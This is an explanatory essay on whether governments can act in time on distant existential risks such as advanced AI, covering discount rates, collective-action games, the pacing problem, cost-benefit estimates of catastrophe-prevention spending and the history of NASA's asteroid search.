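# Short AI timelines and whether institutions can act on distant existential risks

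## Distant risks, short AI timelines and slow institutions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. Reducing these risks falls largely to governments. Critics say governments neglect grave but distant dangers because they discount the future and because each waits for others to pay. Critics also say governments legislate so slowly that advanced AI may arrive before the laws and treaties that should control it.

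### Existential risk and AI timelines

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, begins his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) from the point that economies recover from wars, depressions and pandemics but cannot recover from extinction. Leigh takes a standard formula for social welfare, which adds up wellbeing over time, and multiplies each moment's wellbeing by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 ever after. A recession therefore lowers the amounts being added for a while, but extinction sets all later amounts to zero. "Catastrophic risk" is a broader term. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies it to threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and discusses it together with existential risk because policies against catastrophe generally guard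 against extinction too.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate Leigh quotes, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at 1 in 6. AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend accounts for about 10 percentage points of that, and engineered pandemics for about 3. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, also cited in the lecture, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These figures are judgements, because there is no past frequency to calculate them from. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 1 in 6 comes to about 0.18% a year, or 0.7% over a four-year term of office. Small probabilities accumulate, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, observed, so a risk that looks negligible to each government in turn can still be large over the century.

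An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It is usually a probability distribution rather than a single date. For example, a forecaster might give advanced AI a 25% chance of arriving within four years, 50% within ten and 80% within thirty. Short timelines are forecasts that AI will reach the stated level within a few years. Forecasters disagree, and in the government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

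### Response time and available time

Response time runs from a credible warning to a measure in effect. Officials must first recognise the danger, then legislators or negotiators must decide what to do about it, and then someone must carry the decision out. Available time runs from the same warning to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. A government succeeds only if

recognition + decision + implementation ≤ available time.

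Suppose a warning comes ten years before the point of no return. If people argue for four years over whether the danger is real, then take three years to pass a law and two to write standards and hire inspectors, the law is working after nine years, with one to spare. If the argument lasts two years longer, the same law comes a year too late.

Climate scientists have published a close relative of this condition. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, measure an emergency as

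E = p × D × τ / T,

where p is the probability of a bad outcome, D the damage, τ the reaction time and T the time left in which to intervene. When τ / T exceeds 1, they write, "we have lost control". They put the reaction time for reaching net zero emissions at 30 years at best, while the time left to stop parts of the climate system from tipping might already have shrunk towards zero. Even then they saw something left to save, because people could still influence how fast the damage built up. Extinction offers no such consolation.

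Nobody knows the available time in advance, so the condition can only give a probability of success. If safeguards must be in effect by the day advanced AI arrives, the forecaster above would give a four-year response a 75% chance of success and a ten-year response a 50% chance. The assumption about when safeguards must be in effect matters a good deal, because the available time ends before the system exists if developers have to build them in during training, and after advanced AI arrives if people can still restrain or withdraw a finished system.

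### What a distant loss is worth today

Economists compare sums at different dates by discounting. They mark a future cost or benefit down by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for every year until it falls due. Part of the rate may reflect an expectation that people will be richer later, so that an extra dollar will mean less to them. Another part, pure time preference, counts a benefit for less only because it comes later. For a loss t years away and a yearly rate r,

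present value = loss / (1 + r)^t.

Because t is an exponent, small differences in the rate become enormous over long periods. A loss of $1 trillion has these present values:

| Years until the loss | At 2% a year | At 7% a year | Value at 2% divided by value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $906 billion | $713 billion | 1.3 |
| 25 | $610 billion | $184 billion | 3.3 |
| 100 | $138 billion | $1.2 billion | 120 |

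The choice of discount rate matters much more for distant risks than for near ones. A government that discounts at 7% would not spend $2 billion today to be certain of averting a trillion-dollar loss a century from now. At 2%, it would spend up to $138 billion. If the loss were five years away, it would spend more than $700 billion at either rate.

Governments do change their discount rates. The White House Office of Management and Budget lowered the rate for US federal agencies to 2% in November 2023, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. In February 2025 it rescinded the new guidance and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Economists disagree about which rate is right and whether any should apply to human lives. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus counts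 for more than all 8 billion people now alive. This is correct, because over 500 years that rate divides the weight of a life by about 39 billion.

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to prefer small early benefits to larger later ones. Phillips-Robins gives political scientists' explanation that voters do not reward leaders for spending today to guard against a disaster half a century away, so each leader leaves the problem to the next.

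### Waiting for others to pay

Discounting would be an obstacle even for a single world government. With many governments, there is also the question of who pays. A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Human survival is a global public good. If one country makes its laboratories safer, the risk of a pandemic falls everywhere, but that country pays the whole cost.

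Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to pay for a safety programme. A programme costs the country that runs it 6 units and gives each country a benefit worth 4. In each cell below, A's net gain comes first and B's second.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does not pay** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by not paying, whether B pays (4 against 2) or not (0 against −2). The same is true for B, so neither pays, and both end with 0 when they could have had 2. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. The waste grows with the number of players. Among a hundred countries, a single programme would bring total benefits of 400, but the country that ran it would still lose 2.

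The same table describes a race between AI companies if "pays" means holding back a new model for further testing. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that holds back risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that countries face a similar choice when they believe others are not taking comparable measures. Leigh adds that a more capable system brings its owner profit or strategic advantage, whereas much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and later generations. The table leaves out those later generations, who cannot vote, bargain or sue, so even an agreement that suited every living person might do too little to protect them.

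Real governments can change the payoffs in ways the table omits. They deal with one another repeatedly, sign treaties and can penalise those who break them. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, accepts that societies can overcome ordinary commons problems, such as the depletion of a shared resource, by learning from experience to act together, but argues that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes, the "uncommons" of the title. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

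Self-interest alone could also solve the problem. If the benefit to each country were 7 instead of 4, each would gain by paying, regardless of what the other did.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

A government that is willing to pay must still act in time. Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which is known as the pacing problem. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) describe it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. ("Pacing AI", by contrast, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and rules can keep up.) Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They report that in about a year, AI agents went from reliably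 completing programming tasks that take a human programmer under ten minutes to reliably completing ones that take about half an hour.

Slow lawmaking can leave a technology with no rules or with outdated ones. For instance, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, on the theory that more computing power means more capability. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer, and a threshold based only on training doesn't account for that improvement.

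Even with faster legislatures, new technologies would be hard to control for the reason David Collingridge gave in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). The reason is largely political. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that companies, workers and customers come to depend on the technology and resist restrictions on it. The article also cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who found a related bias in fisheries. While the safe level of fishing is uncertain, political pressure favours optimistic readings of the evidence, and fleets catch too much.

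Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, present AI developers and regulators with a sharp form of the Collingridge dilemma. The developer can change anything about a model before release, but nobody can recall it afterward, however dangerous it proves. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's side of this an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

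Control is still possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules lag behind innovation but quite often catch up. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. In the United States, tighter controls cut estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power generation from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. New technologies often do harm through mechanisms that regulators already understand, such as smoke. Nuclear plants and airliners are harder to analyse, but engineers build several layers of protection into them, and a limited number of competent organisations operate them.

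The article counts catching up as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens along the way. Existential harm is irreversible by definition, so the history of cars and coal is less reassuring than it first seems. The article also finds that risks are harder to manage where the mechanism of harm is new or the technology consists of diffuse, weakly defined capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

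### The two arguments, step by step

The complaint about neglect becomes an argument with five steps, here called the argument from neglect:

1. Preventing a distant existential catastrophe costs money now, while most of the benefit comes later and goes to other countries or to people not yet born.
2. Governments give little weight to benefits that come late or go to outsiders.
3. Therefore each government spends less on prevention than prevention is worth to everyone together.
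4. After an existential catastrophe nobody can make good the shortfall.
5. Therefore institutions are likely to let distant existential risks grow until prevention is no longer possible.

The complaint about slowness, the argument from speed, needs four:

1. Advanced AI may arrive within a few years, and it may pose an existential risk.
2. Safeguards against that risk must be in effect by about the time it arrives.
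3. Laws and treaties usually take longer than that to go from warning to effect.
4. Therefore the response time may exceed the available time, and the safeguards may come too late.

The argument from neglect depends most on its second premise, a factual claim about how governments behave that could be false of some governments or some dangers. The argument from speed is weakest at its third premise, because legislatures may move much faster in an emergency than in ordinary years. The time available should also be counted from the warning rather than from today, so if a government ignored a credible warning for a decade, that decade is part of the time it had to act.

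The argument that governments neglect distant risks is also in tension with the argument that they act too slowly for short AI timelines. If advanced AI is five years away, discounting hardly lowers the value of preventing a disaster, so the argument about neglect has to rest on free-riding and voters' inattention. The argument about speed fails if advanced AI is fifty years away, because governments then have time to legislate. Both arguments can hold for the same danger only in sequence, when governments ignore it while it is distant and then cannot act fast enough once it is near.

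An extension of the two-country game shows how that could happen. A programme still costs 6, but it now brings each country a benefit of 10 on the date the danger arrives, discounted at 5% a year. Twenty-five years before that date, even a joint effort is not worth its cost. At nineteen years, the benefit to each country is worth about 4 today, as in the table above, so both would gain if both paid, but neither pays. At ten years, it is worth just over 6, and each country will pay regardless of what the other does. If the response time is six years, governments have four years in which they are willing to start and can still finish. If it is twelve years, they become willing two years too late.

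The figures are invented, and a treaty, a frightening accident or a lower discount rate would change them. But any real danger raises the same question of whether there is a period when it is close enough to make governments act and still far enough off for them to prevent it.

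## Cost-benefit analysis of preventing extinction

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with its expected benefits, both expressed in money. American agencies have had to carry it out for major regulations since the Reagan administration, and they discount benefits that come later. Researchers who have applied it to programmes for preventing catastrophe find that many have benefits greater than their costs even after discounting, which suggests that discounting does not explain why governments neglect the risk of extinction.

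### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build a discount rate from a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

r = ρ + θg.

Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and θ is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if θ is 2, it does a quarter as much.

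The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the subject for the British government in 2006, set ρ at 0.1%, θ at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) contrasts this with the much higher rates in traditional climate models. Stern saw no moral reason to give people less weight because they will be born later, so his 0.1% reflects only the chance that a catastrophe ends humanity before they are born.

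In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) objected that Stern's case for urgent, sharp cuts in emissions depends decisively on a near-zero rate of pure time preference (ρ). Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns people accept on their savings. The 2008 version of his climate model set ρ at 1.5% and the elasticity of marginal utility (θ) at 2, so with growth of 2% a year the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 5.5%. If ordinary investments earn that much, later generations would gain more from inheriting the investments than from a climate policy with a lower return.

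Nordhaus argued against very low discount rates with an example quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*. Suppose a "wrinkle" in the climate will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today, or 15% of the world's yearly consumption, to remove it, which Nordhaus thought absurd.

At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, a $1 trillion loss a century away has a present value of $249 billion. At 5.5%, its present value is $4.7 billion. If the loss is ten years away, the values are $870 billion and $585 billion, so the choice of rate matters much less.

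Extinction complicates the rule in two ways. First, Stern's discount rate includes 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction, which implies roughly a 10% chance within a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 would raise the 0.1% to about 0.18%. This part of the rate is not a reason to neglect extinction, because a successful policy would reduce it. Second, the growth term matters less than it does for climate damage. Future dollars are discounted because they will go to richer people, but richer people put a higher value on staying alive. If the value of a life rises in proportion to consumption, the growth rate has to be subtracted from the discount rate, leaving 0.1% on Stern's numbers and 3.5% on Nordhaus's. A life saved a century from now is then worth 90% of a life saved today at Stern's rate, or 3% at Nordhaus's.

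### Official discount rates in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prescribes the discount rates for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4, so American agencies don't choose their own values of ρ and θ. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) traces the default from 10% to 7% in 1992, and then to two rates, 3% and 7%, in 2003. Agencies calculate with both the 3% rate, which reflects the return consumers require to postpone consumption, and the 7% rate, which reflects the return on private investment.

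In 2023, OMB replaced both rates with 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the rate stayed at 2% for effects up to 2079 and then declined gradually to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172. The usual argument for a declining rate is that the right rate is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average present value of a dollar due in ten years is the same as at a steady 3.5%. For a dollar due in a century, the equivalent steady rate is 1.7%, because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average.

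OMB returned to the 2003 version after the White House issued an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), on 31 January. The prescribed rates are again 3% and 7%, although the 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. OMB (2026) has since updated a separate set of rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis.

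Specialists disagree about whether the 2023 revision was an improvement. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, thinks a revision was warranted, with some caveats. Another reviewer, in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, writes that most of the reviewers considered the change to the discount rate ill-advised.

The reversal soon affected practical calculations. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff to change the discount rates they use in COBRA, a tool for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air. The EPA went further in January 2026, when it said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of air-pollution rules while it considered other methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*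 (2026). This would leave those benefits out of the cost-benefit total at any discount rate.

The 2025 order also limits costs regardless of benefits. An agency proposing a new regulation must name at least ten existing ones for repeal, and the combined extra cost of all new regulations in fiscal year 2025 had to be "significantly less than zero". An AI safety rule whose benefits were twenty times its costs would still need offsetting repeals, unless a law required the rule, the OMB director exempted it or it counted as a national security measure.

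### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the agencies' method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe over the century. If the risk is the same in each of the ten decades, it is 1.85% a decade.

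With a world population below 9 billion, a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine. An American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some people will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to check wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They budget $400 billion over ten years, although the listed items add up to $320 billion. They assume the programme would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%.

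To compare the two they need a price for a life. The value of a statistical life is the sum an agency counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies infer such sums mainly from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. The calculation then runs as follows:

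1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole cost falls today and the whole benefit comes ten years later, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

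The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost, even though Shulman and Thornley used the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. Using that estimate, and assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

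So discounting does not justify neglecting a danger a decade away, because the programme would still pay for itself at a discount rate of 12% a year. On the cautious assumptions, and with no rise in the value of life, the benefit falls below the $400 billion cost if it comes more than 17 years from now at 7%, 39 years at 3% or 58 years at 2%. A government that discounts at 7% can therefore reasonably put off paying for protection against a danger in the 2060s, but not against one that may come in the 2030s.

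Shulman and Thornley attribute the lack of spending mainly to people's difficulty in grasping such risks and to a collective-action problem within the country: the burden of campaigning for safety far outweighs a citizen's or politician's own share of the benefit. Cooperation between countries would make more programmes worth funding. A programme costing $1 trillion for the same cut in risk would fail a cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but could pass if several countries shared the cost.

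The pandemic part of the programme has firmer support than the rest. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe occur about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and the listed pandemic measures cost less than that. AI safety gets at most $10 billion of the programme, or about 3%, though AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. The programme as a whole could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing.

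### Longtermism and democratic policy

Longtermists hold that making humanity's long-term future go well deserves much more effort than it gets. Their best-known argument for preventing extinction is that enormous numbers of people may live in the future, their lives will probably be good, and more good lives make a better world, so losing them all would be an overwhelming moral loss. Richard Posner, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, and Jason Matheny, in a 2007 article on human extinction, combined this argument with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a precedent but criticise Matheny for counting future generations in a programme's benefits and then judging the result by a spending threshold that governments set for ordinary policies.

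In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reject basing democratic policy on the argument that extinction is especially bad because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from existing. One reason is that many citizens don't accept that failing to create future generations is so great a loss. The argument would also justify extreme policies, because if extinction is bad enough, almost any sacrifice is worth a tiny reduction in its probability. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or keep colonies underground with residents trained to rebuild civilisation. To fund all this, the government would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks, and voters would remove it from office.

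They also think the sacrifices would add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and the later ones partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. On their own, safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points. If an early-warning network has already halved the second chance, they would reduce it by only 0.25 points.

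Shelters for restarting civilisation are an exception, since they would save few people now alive but could matter greatly to humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley propose that the government spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.

Ord disputed the claim that longtermism goes too far. He argued that many moral outlooks treat human extinction as especially bad, including backward-looking ones, such as the idea that each generation belongs to a partnership with past and future generations that it has no right to end. People who give everyone equal weight regardless of where they are born still accept limits on what a government may demand of its citizens, and people who do so regardless of when they are born can accept the same limits. Ord's own proposals are also moderate. In *The Precipice*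 he suggested raising global spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world output, with perhaps 1% as a longer-term target.

Shulman and Thornley replied that such arguments may be sound but give governments no threshold for spending. A finance ministry has to know how much a programme must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs. Ord seems right that longtermism does not require extreme sacrifice, but the limits he has in mind come from other moral principles or from political feasibility, which do not supply a budget figure. Cost-benefit analysis does, if officials have probabilities to put into it.

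### How much to spend on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley test a given programme, while the Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk alone. He starts by multiplying the risk of death by the value of a life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the average American produces in a year. He observes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

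In Jones's model a person divides income between consumption now and spending that lowers a one-off extinction risk at the end of the period. The best division satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V.

On the left is the satisfaction from consuming one more dollar. On the right is the satisfaction from spending that dollar on safety, which is the fall in the extinction risk δ multiplied by the discounted value of future life, βV. If the right side were larger, the person would gain by moving a dollar from consumption to safety. Rearranged, the condition becomes

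s / (1 − s) = ε × δ × v,

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. For v Jones divides $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180. He takes 1% for the risk and, as a cautious guess, 0.01 for ε. The product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

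so spending of roughly 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

To find the optimal level of spending, Jones has to specify how much spending reduces the risk. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years away, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result gives no weight to future generations. Including concern for one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimum to 29.5%.

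Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges around the baseline. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The reason for the zeros is easiest to see in his approximate solution,

s ≈ W − 1/(ξT).

W is the willingness to pay, meaning the value of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, W is 0.60, ξ is 0.5 and T is 10, so the approximation suggests spending 0.60 − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.40, or 40% of GDP. That is far above the true optimum, because the approximation ignores that as spending grows, people miss their lost consumption more and each further dollar achieves less, so it works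 better for small amounts.

When W is smaller than the deduction, even the first dollar is not worth spending. This happens if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, if money is a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. Spending nothing can therefore be right even for people who care about the future, if the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

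### The effect of a shorter period

The deduction 1/(ξT) doubles when T halves, because money has less time to work. This is the point at which short timelines enter the calculation. In the baseline, Jones's full solution gives these results:

| Years until the danger | Deduction 1/(ξT) | Best yearly spending | Share of removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 16.9% of GDP | 44% |
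| 10 | 0.20 | 15.8% of GDP | 67% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 10.2% of GDP | 76% |

With five years instead of ten, the country spends slightly more each year but little more than half as much in total, and it is left with a higher risk. Yearly spending rises despite the larger deduction because people who die sooner lose more years of life, and because a country that has bought less protection has not yet used up the most effective measures.

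Whether a closer danger justifies spending more or less each year depends on the size of the risk. If the starting risk is 0.5%, Jones's equation gives annual spending of 8.3% of GDP with ten years to go, but only about 4.7% with five. In either case, the money buys less safety when the danger is closer. In the two-country game of the previous section, each government became more willing to pay as the danger approached, because the game, unlike Jones's model, assumed that a programme was as effective late as early.

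### Uncertain risks and uncertain remedies

Ord's 10% for AI makes up most of Shulman and Thornley's 17%. He reached it by multiplying two estimates, a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within a century and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Someone who was certain that it would arrive within ten years, and kept the 20%, would put an American's risk of dying from AI in that decade at 11% or more. If they instead thought catastrophe a hundred times less likely than Ord does, they would put the risk near 0.1%. Surveys of AI researchers don't settle the matter, because small changes in wording have shifted their answers implausibly far.

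Shulman and Thornley reply, fairly, that the estimates need only exceed some low value. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points, about 3% of the 1.85% risk they start from. But if the true risk is a tenth as large, the programme must remove about a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

They support the assumed cut by imagining a vast number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, and many readers might agree, but no trial or historical record supports the figure. Jones has no data for ξ either. He draws it uniformly from between 0 and 0.99, which leaves only about a 10% chance that spending a year's entire GDP would remove less than a tenth of the removable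 risk. A pessimist about AI safety research would choose a different range and get many more zeros. In his model, too, spending can never increase the risk, but some safety research might help developers build more capable systems sooner.

The 8.1% figure is the average of the amounts that would be best in each simulation if people knew the true numbers. A government has to choose one amount without knowing them, and Jones doesn't calculate what that amount should be.

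A smaller difficulty is that agencies often infer the value of a statistical life from small changes in risk, of about 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers each American's risk by between 5 and 6 in 10,000 over a decade, which is fairly close to the changes behind those estimates. Jones's 1% risk is a hundred times the usual change, and people cannot keep paying the same amount per unit of risk once the total exceeds their income. His model allows for this by making consumption more valuable as it shrinks, but its starting value of $10 million per statistical life still comes from small risks.

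### Money and delay

Jones's baseline optimum is $4.4 trillion a year, out of an American GDP of about $28 trillion, or $85,000 per person. AI safety research probably could not use that much money. Laboratories need people who take years to train, and a larger budget cannot by itself make a company wait for the research results. Jones writes that the actions of AI companies have huge effects on others, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

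The sums make more sense if spending includes income that a country gives up. Most of the 4% of GDP that the United States "spent" on Covid-19 was lost economic activity. A country that held back a dangerous AI system would also lose output. Getting legal authority and agreement with competitors would then be a bigger obstacle than finding the funds.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2024, in a result that Jones cites, that it may be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 if it is harmless, but has a 5% chance of being harmful. A year of testing would reveal which it is, but would reduce the gain to 9.5. If a harmful version causes an irreversible loss of 100, adopting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9. If users could withdraw the harmful version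 after losing only 2, adopting now would be worth 9.4, which is more than waiting.

The example assumes that a year of testing gives the answer. If we learn nothing from the testing, the delay only postpones the risk. Delay also has drawbacks. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI lowers ordinary mortality, people may reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have suggested that faster growth may even be safer, since it could shorten the time a society spends rich enough to build dangerous technologies but too poor to protect itself well.

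### Current spending on AI safety

Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. They base this on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, and spending has probably grown considerably since. They also mention $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation. Their own programme includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year.

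Jones's figures are far larger. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, 2,800 times the old spending estimate of $100 million. His back-of-the-envelope figure of 1.8% would be about $500 billion, and the average of his simulations about $2.3 trillion. Even if spending has risen a hundredfold since the old estimate, to $10 billion, it is still less than 0.04% of GDP.

The figures of $1 billion and $4.4 trillion a year are too far apart for either to serve as a budget. Much of the gap arises because Shulman and Thornley priced a list of projects that people could start now, whereas Jones assumed that useful projects would remain available at any level of spending and calculated the level at which spending should stop. The case for spending more than $100 million is much stronger than the case for any particular larger sum. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $1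 billion a year for ten years would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

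## The search for dangerous asteroids

Asteroid impact is one of the few extinction risks that a government has set a numerical target for reducing. The last impact to cause a mass extinction happened 66 million years ago, and the next may be just as far in the future. Even so, the United States has funded a search since the 1990s, and astronomers have found nearly all of the largest near-Earth asteroids. The search for medium-sized ones is many years behind schedule.

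### From the dinosaurs to Spaceguard

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from the end of the age of dinosaurs contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had struck the Earth and thrown up enough dust to darken the sky. Geologists later identified the crater at Chicxulub in Mexico. According to *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (Wiener and Hamilton, 2025), about 75% of species died out.

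Congress asked NASA to study the danger in 1990. Two years later a NASA workshop proposed the Spaceguard Survey, which took its name from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. The plan was to find most of the large objects within 25 years using six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund them.

In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. According to the magazine Astronomy (2025), the event alerted Congress and NASA to the danger of impacts. In 1998 Congress told NASA to search for asteroids more than 1 km across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe wherever they hit by dimming the sun and ruining harvests. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or 20% of the total.

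### The 1998 and 2005 goals

| | 1998 goal | 2005 goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 km | 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 m |
| Deadline | 2008 | 2020 |
| Cost | About $4 million a year for most of the first decade | $41 million for the search programme in 2025, plus $1.6 billion for a space telescope |
| Result | Reached by about 2011; now about 95% | Missed; 40% to 45% found |

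NASA lists 874 asteroids larger than 1 km and estimates that 50 remain to be found. None of the known ones is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The warning came in 1980, the decision in 1998 and the promised result in about 2011. The response took 31 years, which was soon enough only because no large asteroid was heading for the Earth.

In 2005 Congress wrote the second goal into law, which was to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger. There are about 25,000 of them, and one that size could devastate a region. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford the search. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, reports that the share found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025. At that pace NASA would reach 90% in about 2048.

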